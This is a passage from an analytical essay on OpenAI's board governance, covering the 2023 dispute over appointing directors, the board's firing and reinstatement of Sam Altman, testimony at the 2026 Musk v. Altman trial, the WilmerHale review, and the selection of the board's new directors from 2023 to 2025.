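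According to the digest, Toner and McCauley wanted such a person because they felt they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's GPT models were. They already cared about safety, so they were looking for competence at least as much as commitment. This fits McCauley's testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), that there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

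Why Altman and Brockman resisted is less clear, and none of these accounts quotes them on it. Gwern's explanation, which Willison (2023) reposted, depends on counting votes. If a new director needs a majority and the board is split three to three, either side can block any candidate. But if one side gets a candidate through, it leads four to three and can fill every later vacancy by itself. On this view, the directors were deciding who would control the board for years, and a candidate's merits could hardly settle that.

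Removing a director could also change the balance between employees and outsiders. In October 2023, Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board over a research paper she had co-written that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). He said he worried, among other things, about how a director's criticism would look to regulators already investigating the company. Without Toner, the three employees would have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders. But the two groups were less firmly divided than Gwern's model assumes, because Sutskever joined the outsiders in dismissing Altman a month later.

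Altman may also have distrusted the candidates' connections. Hagey reports that the investor Peter Thiel repeatedly warned him that effective altruists concerned with AI safety had taken over the company. Zvi considers that story false and irrelevant to the dismissal, but thinks fears of this kind contributed to the attempt to remove Toner. Altman could also have objected on more respectable grounds. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat with her on the six-member advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy mostly funded. A candidate from Open Philanthropy would have been the third of seven directors with ties to one funder, whose former head was married to a founder of a rival lab.

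### Whether the network was too narrow

Loeber makes this complaint about directors already on the board, calling it inappropriate for two of the six to be so closely associated with one ideological organization because their votes would be predictable and their independence doubtful. A reader of his timeline questioned who gets to define an organization as ideological. The objection is fair, since people can have predictable views without being ideological, as accountants do about auditing. But it is still a concern if directors come from a small circle with the same sources of information.

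Others objected to the original bargain. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that OpenAI had little need for the money and was really getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety venture. After the 2023 crisis, a participant in the *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* complained that effective altruists had lent Altman money and credibility before they had good reason to trust him. These critics thought the people seeking commitment from OpenAI had vetted its leaders too lightly. Open Philanthropy did plan to review each year whether the partnership was making a concrete difference.

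The reply is that OpenAI had almost nobody else to ask in 2017. By Hoffman's count, the OpenAI grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which suggests how small the field was, even for a foundation that had made it a priority. Anyone who had spent years on AI risk would probably have known Karnofsky or taken his foundation's money. A board that insisted on candidates outside this circle would have ended up with people who had not thought about the problem, and directors like Hoffman and Hurd already gave it plenty of stature.

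That reply was much weaker by the time of the deadlock. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some were senior computer scientists with no known obligation to Open Philanthropy. Toner and McCauley could have proposed one of them, and Altman would have found it harder to reject that candidate as not independent.

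## The November 2023 firing and the argument over the directors' fitness

On Friday 17 November 2023, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel before going to a Formula One race. Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and would announce it shortly, and Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Four of the six directors had voted to fire him: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

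The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon began working to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to the New Yorker article that Zvi quotes. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire him. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, Sutskever confirmed at the Musk v. Altman trial that the remaining directors had met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

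More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Four days after the firing, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Taylor and Summers.

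### The case against the four directors

In their letter, the employees accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission". Vinod Khosla, an early investor, complained instead that the directors were too devoted to a creed. He blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and said that misapplying it could have delayed the benefits of AI, as Fortune reported in December 2023. The two complaints are consistent only if effective altruists understand the mission differently from OpenAI's employees.

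Khosla's explanation doesn't easily account for all four votes, because only Toner and McCauley had known ties to effective altruism. The other two votes came from Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and D'Angelo, who ran a technology company that partly depended on OpenAI's products. Toner also denied that she and her colleagues wanted to slow OpenAI down.

The talks with Anthropic give the suspicion some support, however. Toner's October 2023 paper had compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's, and a month later she was on a board that was discussing handing OpenAI over to Anthropic. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, she traced the links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, and then to his wife at Anthropic. None of this shows that Toner wanted to help a rival. By that weekend the board also badly needed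 someone to run the company, and few other organizations could have done it. But a director with such ties should expect people to ask about them, and the talks might have raised less suspicion if a better-known outsider had chaired the board.

The charge of youth is weak. Fortune noted that Toner, who was 31, quickly acquired an unflattering reputation online, but Altman himself was only 38. Lack of board experience is a more serious complaint, and Sutskever, one of the group, supported it. In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the process before the firing had been correct. He said it was rushed "because the board was inexperienced", and when she asked in what, he said "in board matters".

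The remark calls for some caution, because Sutskever was describing a process he had helped lead and was answering a lawyer whose client wanted the old board to look unfit. He had also been on the board for about six years, D'Angelo and McCauley for about five, and Toner for two, so they knew OpenAI's board well enough. They probably lacked experience of other boards, and in particular of removing a powerful chief executive, which most directors never do.

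Sutskever's other answers suggest that the outside directors had limited contact with the company. He dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023. He saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings, and he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person. He said they seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he regarded them as experts in AI safety, but his own lawyer objected and he never answered. Most outside directors of large companies would look similar on this evidence, though most do not try to replace the chief executive so abruptly.

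### Weak preparation and a vague explanation

The complaints about preparation are the best supported. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He feared a leak, so he sent it to them in a form that would disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

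Sutskever had not checked much of the memo. It included a story that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not ask that executive. He also did not ask Brockman about a similar story in the memo concerning him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He told her he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

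The directors were also unprepared for what followed. Sutskever was one of only four people who could have responded for the board when Microsoft offered to absorb the staff. He testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know about the offer at first, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

The directors' choice of Murati as interim chief executive went wrong almost at once. She had complained about Altman for a long time, and the directors seem to have assumed that she would support removing him. According to Khaleej Times, she testified in 2026 that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind blew, without realizing that she was the one who would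 decide it. This fairly describes how much depended on Murati, but it also implies that the directors relied on her support without first securing it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he repeatedly asked directors what had happened and got no meaningful answer. He called their handling of the firing "amateur city", according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" but gave no examples, so outsiders could not judge whether the charge justified firing him.

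The directors may have had a decent reason for some of their silence. Executives had given them evidence in confidence, and publishing it would have exposed those executives to Altman, who might return. But the directors could presumably have described some incidents of their own, such as the ones Toner described six months later, after the staff had made up their minds.

### How much the employees' letter proves

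Taylor has said that over 95% of employees asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation. That figure shows that the directors had lost the confidence of almost all the staff, but it is weaker evidence of what the employees thought of Altman.

Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, even though they had supplied most of the case against Altman. Sutskever told the court that signing was a "Hail Mary" and that he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. People who believed Altman was dishonest could still sign sincerely, because they were choosing between his return and the loss of the company.

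Toner thinks managers presented that choice misleadingly. In a May 2024 interview on the TED AI Show podcast, she said employees heard early on that either Altman would come back with a new board of his choosing or the company would collapse. Some employees were about to make a lot of money by selling shares in a planned offer, and others liked their teams or their work. She also said people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces the transcript.

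The claim about fear is hard to check because frightened people are unlikely to speak publicly, but there is some indirect support for it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that, as became known in May 2024, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they broke an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that the terms should not have existed. The agreements covered people who were leaving, so they do not explain why current employees signed, but they suggest that criticism could be expensive.

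### What the directors said they were not told

Toner's defence is that Altman had made it impossible for the board to supervise the company. In the TED interview she said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also said that after her paper appeared, he lied to other directors to push her off the board.

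*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* finds most of these examples weaker than they sound. ChatGPT ran on a model that outside developers had been able to use for about eight months, and staff treated the release as minor. Some bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Altman said he had discussed a general release plan with the board. Nobody has produced a rule that required him to report this release.

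That last point counts against the directors too. If they wanted to know about releases in advance, they could have required it in writing. But Zilis, who had no part in the firing, confirmed in testimony that they were annoyed at the time. Toner herself has described the episode more mildly, telling a Swiss interviewer in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that it showed how fast AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure.

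OpenAI says it put the Startup Fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to start it, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. In April 2024 it announced that he no longer owned the fund. *An evaluation* found no public statement in which Altman had denied all financial interest in OpenAI, although he told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in it. Toner was speaking about what he told the board, which is not public. Even if the arrangement was harmless, the directors should have known about it, because they could not apply OpenAI's rule on financial stakes without knowing who had one.

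The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection. *An evaluation* judges the evidence equivocal. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he at one point expressed support for removing her. Altman therefore had at least one director's support, though he may have misrepresented McCauley's position.

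Toner also said that no single example decided the matter. She said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors about their own experiences with Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots. At the 2026 trial she described "a pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the 2026 trial added

The testimony strengthened the directors' account of why they acted. Futurism's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination* reports that McCauley described "repeated crisis events stemming from Sam's behavior" and real doubts about whether the board could trust what he told it. She was defending her own decision, however, so a sceptic could discount most of this.

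Murati's evidence is better. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). By 2026 Murati ran a competing company, so she had some reason to criticize Altman. But she had also fought to bring him back, and the testimony made her own conduct in 2023 harder to explain.

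This was apparently an incident from Sutskever's memo that involved the model GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted in his deposition that he had never asked the lawyer involved and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. So the directors may well have been right about what Altman told Murati and yet have done very little to establish it.

Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy business person". When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look incompetent. The evidence from both sides is consistent with the board having good reason to distrust Altman and handling his removal badly.

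In an interview recorded in November 2026 for The Verge's podcast Decoder, host Nilay Patel asked Toner whether she would make the same decision again. Infobae reports that she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful. She also said that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, "we are in pretty bad shape", so she favours different structures with more people and perspectives.

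### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the firing. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report.

According to the summary, the firing followed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. The lawyers concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. They also found that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was moving, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

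The lawyers criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to its concerns. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI. Toner later said they knew it would be painful, which is compatible with this if they expected a few bad weeks and not a mass resignation.

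The summary does not say whether Altman lied, whether the directors were justified in losing trust in him, or whether they were fit for their seats. *An evaluation* notes that law firms usually leave such judgements to the client, and that companies don't usually publish internal investigations. "Did not mandate removal" probably means that the law did not require the board to fire him, which would be true of many chief executives whom a board could reasonably dismiss.

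Readers also disagreed about the finding on safety. People who thought the board had panicked about a dangerous new model could take it as a refutation. But Toner had already said in December 2023 that the firing was about trust, not AI safety, and she has complained that the directors could not tell how well the safety processes were working. For a director of a mission-bound developer, the board's losing its ability to detect danger might be reason enough to act, even if it had not detected any.

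In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. *An evaluation* calls this ironic, since people had criticized the old board for the same lack of detail.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step was to commission an outside review. This is a good answer to any suggestion that Altman installed them, but it does not answer the complaint about secrecy, because readers still had to rely on a summary published by the company that had reinstated him. Taylor's separate statement to the TED AI Show repeated the lawyers' list of things that had not motivated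 the firing, but did not mention the lawyers' conclusion that the old board had described its reasons accurately.

### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

In their most damaging accusation, the employees wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. To many people this sounded like proof of fanaticism.

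Sutskever said in his deposition that executives argued at a meeting with the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, in words even more direct than his paraphrase. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that a company lawyer had warned her that OpenAI might collapse and that she would breach her legal duties unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic and defended the view that OpenAI's collapse might "align with the mission".

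This is hard to dispute as a general claim. OpenAI's Charter allows for the company to step aside for another project, and a charity's directors must at least be able to imagine that its purpose would be better served without the organization. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but that in November 2023 it was "definitely" no.

The facts that weekend were mostly against the claim. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work, with plenty of money and computing power, for a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would have kept its principles but lost the people it was supposed to oversee. A merger with Anthropic might have kept some of the work under a safety-minded developer. But Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea, and it is hard to see how directors whom the staff had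 already rejected could have made them accept it.

But taking Altman back also damaged the mission if the directors were right about him. Later directors would know that a chief executive with the staff behind him could reverse his own dismissal. A board that promises never to risk the company's survival gives control to anyone who can credibly threaten to destroy the company. Toner may have meant the remark partly as a refusal to negotiate under that kind of threat. In 2024 she said that she and her colleagues had not wanted the company to fall apart.

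Directors who all put the mission first could still disagree about whether to reinstate Altman. In a made-up example, one director scores outcomes by how well they serve the mission, giving 100 points to OpenAI continuing under a new chief executive, 70 to Altman's return, and 30 to the staff leaving for Microsoft. If q is the chance that the staff leave if the board refuses to reinstate him, refusing scores 100 − 70q on average, which beats reinstating him when q is below about 43%. A second director, who differs from the first only in giving Altman's return 90 points, should reinstate him once q passes about 14%. A third, who agrees with the first except in giving the move to Microsoft 60 points, can refuse until q reaches 75%.

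These three directors are equally committed to the mission. They disagree about how bad Altman was, what the staff would do at Microsoft, and how seriously to take a signature on a letter. The employees may also have cared about the mission, but thought that Altman's return would be good and losing the company would be very bad.

If selectors had tested commitment before 2023 by asking candidates whether they would put the mission ahead of the company, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would all have said yes, and Altman probably would have too. They disagreed about what would justify losing the company. Selectors could ask candidates what they would do if most of the staff threatened to leave over a safety decision, or what they would need to know before they preferred a merger or closure to continuing under management they did not trust. A thoughtful candidate would not have a fixed answer.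 A candidate who found such questions absurd would be showing that they put the company first, and one who answered too easily might be equally worrying.

Sutskever's reversal would be hard to score on a test of commitment to the mission, even now. Voting to remove Altman, a friend, took independence of mind, but a few days later he voted to reinstate him. Critics could say that he gave way when the decision became costly. He testified that he expected the company to be destroyed, and he had said in his deposition that he was not worried about losing his own equity, which would be worth about $7 billion by May 2026. If his forecast was right, commitment to the mission required him to change his mind.

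### Which failures better vetting could have prevented

The table groups the directors' failures by what they mainly lacked and gives a judgement on whether choosing different directors would have helped.

| What went wrong | What the directors lacked | Would different directors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| They learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter | Information | Perhaps, if someone had insisted on written reporting rules |
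| They relied on two executives, partly for hearsay | Information and experience | Yes, someone who had overseen an investigation |
| They gave Altman no hearing and Microsoft no warning | Experience | Yes, though a warning could have cost them the vote |
| They chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back | Experience | Probably |
| They gave the staff and investors almost no reasons | Experience | Probably |
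| The staff could leave together for Microsoft | Power | Only a little |

A requirement for board experience would have helped most with the middle rows. An experienced director might have proposed putting Altman on leave while outside lawyers investigated, before the board decided whether to fire him. Someone who knew the company's calendar might also have noticed that employees were about to sell shares and suggested waiting. Directors could have proposed either step whatever they believed about AI risk.

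But more experienced directors would have had the same reason for secrecy. Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. Sutskever said Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". They had four of the six votes, so one change of mind before the vote would have left a three-to-three tie. Sutskever did change his mind within days, under pressure from colleagues and employees, so the worry was sensible.

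The board also acted in a hurry despite including an experienced executive who seems to have wanted evidence. Sutskever thought D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, had most likely asked him for the memo. One such director may not be enough, or running a company may not teach much about removing a chief executive.

It is less clear whether directors of greater stature would have acted at all. Taylor and Summers received WilmerHale's findings and kept Altman, which is some evidence that they would not have. They may have concluded that the old board was wrong about him. But they decided after the staff had shown that they would leave without him, so their choice is a poor guide to what they would have done in October 2023. People of stature also tend to have more to lose from a public failure and more acquaintances who would call to argue with them.

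A well-known board might have had a better chance of making the decision stick. Nadella testified that Microsoft needed clarity because it had built so much on OpenAI's technology. He said he had not pressed the board to reinstate Altman, although Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return. If he mainly wanted stability, a former Treasury Secretary who called on Friday morning with clear reasons and a permanent successor might have persuaded him to wait, and without Microsoft's offer the employees would have had nowhere obvious to go together. But if he mainly wanted Altman, the call would only have given him more time to act.

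The old directors agreed to leave, but Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation, and Taylor and Summers were acceptable to the directors who had fired him. Toner has stressed that the staff had been told to expect one of two other outcomes. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the investigation's conclusions.

The chance that a board removes an untrustworthy chief executive depends on whether it acts and whether its decision survives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a committed board with little stature acts 80% of the time when it should and prevails in 20% of those cases, so it succeeds 16% of the time. A board with great stature and little commitment acts 30% of the time and prevails in 60% of those cases, so it succeeds 18% of the time. A mixed board that acts 60% of the time and prevails in half of those cases succeeds 30%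 of the time. The mixed board has this advantage only if its members can agree, and the directors of 2023 had spent a year failing to agree on a single appointment.

Toner and McCauley were more pessimistic. They wrote in The Economist that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". On this view, no standard for choosing directors would have been enough, because staff and investors would still have had billions of dollars at stake. Their failure to remove Sam Altman is imperfect evidence for this, because they prepared badly and no well-prepared board has yet tried.

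## OpenAI's turn to executives, lawyers and a general, 2023 to 2025

Altman and the old directors agreed on a new board within days, while most of the staff were threatening to leave. Some of the bargaining became public in 2026, when text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives became evidence in Musk v. Altman. *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026), an article by the news site GeekWire, quotes the messages in which Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself returning as chief executive but without a seat. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and "too risky a proposition". Altman wrote that he would accept Summers because he wanted to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

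In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Altman said that the executives and the old directors needed new directors whom both groups found reasonable, and that nobody has time for a rigorous process "on the battlefield". He said the old directors had suggested Summers. He thought he had suggested Taylor before that weekend, but Taylor had been too busy to join.

Summers was the choice of the people who had fired Altman, D'Angelo had voted to fire him, and Taylor was Altman's own candidate. This is good evidence that Altman did not simply install his friends. But he could have refused to return, so in practice all three needed his consent. Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune that Altman had "secured a more favorable board", which is hard to deny because the previous board had just dismissed him.

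OpenAI gave no reasons for choosing the three. Its first post, reprinted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*, named them and said the parties were still working out the details. None of these accounts describes anyone asking Taylor or Summers about AI risk.

### Who ran the search, and what they wanted

The three directors were to appoint up to six more, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, so the board would still choose its own members. On 29 November 2023, in messages to staff that OpenAI published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Taylor promised a diverse board with collective experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy". None of the accounts of the search mentions a recruitment firm.

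Microsoft had some influence on the list of candidates. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI appointed her in March 2024. She would have been an obvious candidate for a nonprofit's board without his help. But nobody in the published exchanges screened candidates for ties that might hurt the mission, as Nadella did for ties that might hurt Microsoft.

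Altman said on the podcast that Taylor wanted to hire later directors in slates, meaning groups with complementary skills, and that they had looked for people with experience of nonprofits, of running companies, and of law and governance. The three directors added in March 2024 closely fit these criteria. Desmond-Hellmann had run a foundation, Fidji Simo was running the grocery-delivery company Instacart, and Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony.

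Fridman asked whether Altman looked at track record or just had conversations, and Altman said he did both. He said that for some jobs he ignores track record and looks only at how fast a person is improving, but for directors he cares much more about track record because experience is "very hard to replace". Earlier in the interview, he had complained that the old board lacked experienced directors.

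He also wanted some technical experts, and people who would ask how to deploy AI to help the world most. That was the closest he came to describing commitment to the mission, and it suggests someone who would think more about how to release a model than whether to. He did not mention readiness to oppose the chief executive, though that would be a little odd for a chief executive to request. He said that a nonprofit's directors answer only to themselves, and that he would like OpenAI's to answer to "the world as a whole" as far as that was practical.

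Choosing directors as a group is sensible, and bank supervisors judge a board's knowledge collectively for the same reason. Commitment to the mission could have been one of the requirements for the group, but it was not on Altman's list.

### What OpenAI gave as its reasons

The table covers all ten appointments from November 2023 to January 2025, including D'Angelo, who stayed, and Altman, who returned. Its sources are the messages of 29 November 2023 for the first three directors and OpenAI's formal announcements for the rest.

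The table lists the qualities OpenAI said each person would bring to the board, excluding past jobs. AI safety, the mission and independence each get a "yes" only if OpenAI connected them to that person's appointment. Independence includes both freedom from ties to the company and readiness to challenge its managers.

| Director | Announced | Post held | Qualities named | AI safety | Mission | Independence |
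|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Nov 2023 | Former co-chief executive, Salesforce | None | No | No | No |
| Larry Summers | Nov 2023 | Economist, former US Treasury Secretary | None | No | No | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Nov 2023 | Chief executive, Quora | None | No | No | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 8 March 2024 | Former chief executive, Gates Foundation | Leading global organizations, dealing with regulation | No | Yes | No |
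| Nicole Seligman | 8 March 2024 | Former general counsel, Sony | Same | No | Yes | No |
| Fidji Simo | 8 March 2024 | Chief executive, Instacart | Same | No | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | 8 March 2024 | Chief executive, OpenAI | None | No | No | No |
| Paul Nakasone | 13 June 2024 | Retired general, former head of the NSA | Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | 8 August 2024 | Head of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon | AI safety, alignment, robustness | Yes | Yes | No |
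| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 14 January 2025 | Chief executive, Global Infrastructure Partners | Infrastructure, finance, strategy | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI linked six of the ten appointments to the mission, two to AI safety and none to independence. If any mention in the text counted, the totals would be ten for the mission and six for safety. The word "independent" appears only in the November messages, where it describes the review of Altman's firing and the committee that would oversee it.

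Some of the codes are debatable. Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for supporting the mission during the crisis, but he did not cite that as a reason for choosing them, so they get a "no". Ogunlesi's "yes" is generous, because OpenAI's announcement of his appointment refers to "our mission toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and leaves out the part about benefiting humanity.

Taylor welcomed the directors appointed in March, June and August 2024 with nearly the same phrase about OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so it tells us little about them individually.

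Announcements show only the reasons a company is willing to give publicly, and Taylor may have privately questioned every candidate about catastrophic risk for an hour. Companies also rarely advertise a new director as someone who will make trouble, though the OpenAI Foundation praised people who challenge assumptions when it appointed Christiano in 2026. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI evidently did not see this as the quality to publicize in a director.

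### The case for experienced directors

The new board's supporters could argue that many of the failures of November 2023 came from inexperience, and that the new directors had plenty of experience. Seligman had overseen legal and compliance work at Sony. Desmond-Hellmann had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she worked on early gene-targeted cancer drugs. Drug companies have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, so she had probably seen more rigorous testing than most people who build AI.

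Recruiters who advise boards had asked for much of this. In MacLellan's *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023), Lau expected Taylor and Summers to bring "a sense of order". Patricia Lenkov of Agility Executive Search wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience, and more directors, because a small board is prone to groupthink. MacLellan criticized the first three directors for all being white men. By June 2024 the board had grown to eight, and the new members included a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert and three women.

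In March 2024 OpenAI's board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest, an anonymous hotline for staff, and a committee on mission and strategy, according to OpenAI's account of the WilmerHale review. The hotline could give directors information that does not pass through the chief executive, which the old board badly lacked. The committee gave some directors the job of thinking about the mission, whatever they privately felt about it. In *OpenAI* (2024), a blog post about the expanded board, Zvi was sceptical about the hotline because he thought Altman's way of running the company would keep safety concerns from being raised properly.

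Some people who worried about AI risk also saw merit in the outcome. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Shear, the interim chief executive whom the old board had appointed, said the outcome had "maximized safety". Shear had helped to negotiate it, so he was not a neutral judge.

Zvi disliked the new board, but he made a better argument for it than most of its admirers did. He noted that the three newcomers had the gravitas the old directors lacked and no known strong bonds to Altman. He also noted that most people become concerned about extinction from AI once somebody raises the subject, so directors who had never discussed it might take it seriously when they had to. He thought that in another crisis, Altman might find he had "unleashed a rather different set of monsters".

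A director without a public position on AI risk would be harder to dismiss as an ideologue, which is how Khosla had dismissed the old board. If she concluded that a model was dangerous, investors and officials who already trusted her would probably listen.

### Directors with no known views on AI risk

Zvi objected that nobody knew whether they would reach that conclusion. As far as he could tell, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo had no technical understanding of AI and had never spoken publicly about its dangers. With Sutskever, Brockman and Toner gone, no director except perhaps D'Angelo could check Altman's technical claims. Busy people usually accept claims they cannot check, and Zvi expected the board to let Altman do as he liked unless a problem came to its attention.

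He wanted the board to include at least one technical expert besides Altman and at least one strong advocate for concern about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. He said neither would have control on a board of seven or nine. Two such seats would hardly have amounted to a takeover by effective altruists, and would have left plenty of room for executives.

BNN Bloomberg described Summers's "adamant belief" that AI would displace white-collar workers, along with his deep ties to Wall Street and Washington. Job loss is a serious concern about AI, but it bears only indirectly on whether to halt a dangerous model.

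Other critics wanted directors with different qualities. The Revolving Door Project's *Larry Summers’ Ascent to OpenAI Board Is Awful News for Humanity* took Summers's appointment as proof that OpenAI was "unserious about the interests of humanity", mostly because of his views on cryptocurrency and inflation. In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, Chavez proposed a political strategist, a computer scientist with knowledge across disciplines, and specialists in data ethics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. This board would have been more varied, but Chavez was still choosing people for their knowledge, which doesn't make a director more willing to speak up in meetings.

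### Sympathy with the chief executive

Many observers expected the new board to side with Altman. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (2023) predicted that the board would probably be more sympathetic to growing as fast as possible. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* reported that the previous board had included academics and researchers, while the new directors had extensive backgrounds in business and technology. Those backgrounds alone are weak evidence that the directors would side with Altman, since D'Angelo was also a technology executive and had voted to fire him.

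Their later conduct is somewhat better evidence. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman, and Taylor called the conclusion unanimous. That presumably included D'Angelo, who either found the evidence against Altman weaker than he had believed or decided that another fight would do more harm. In May, Taylor and Summers called Altman "highly forthcoming" in their reply to Toner and McCauley (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024). In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, doubted that the reply was written in good faith.

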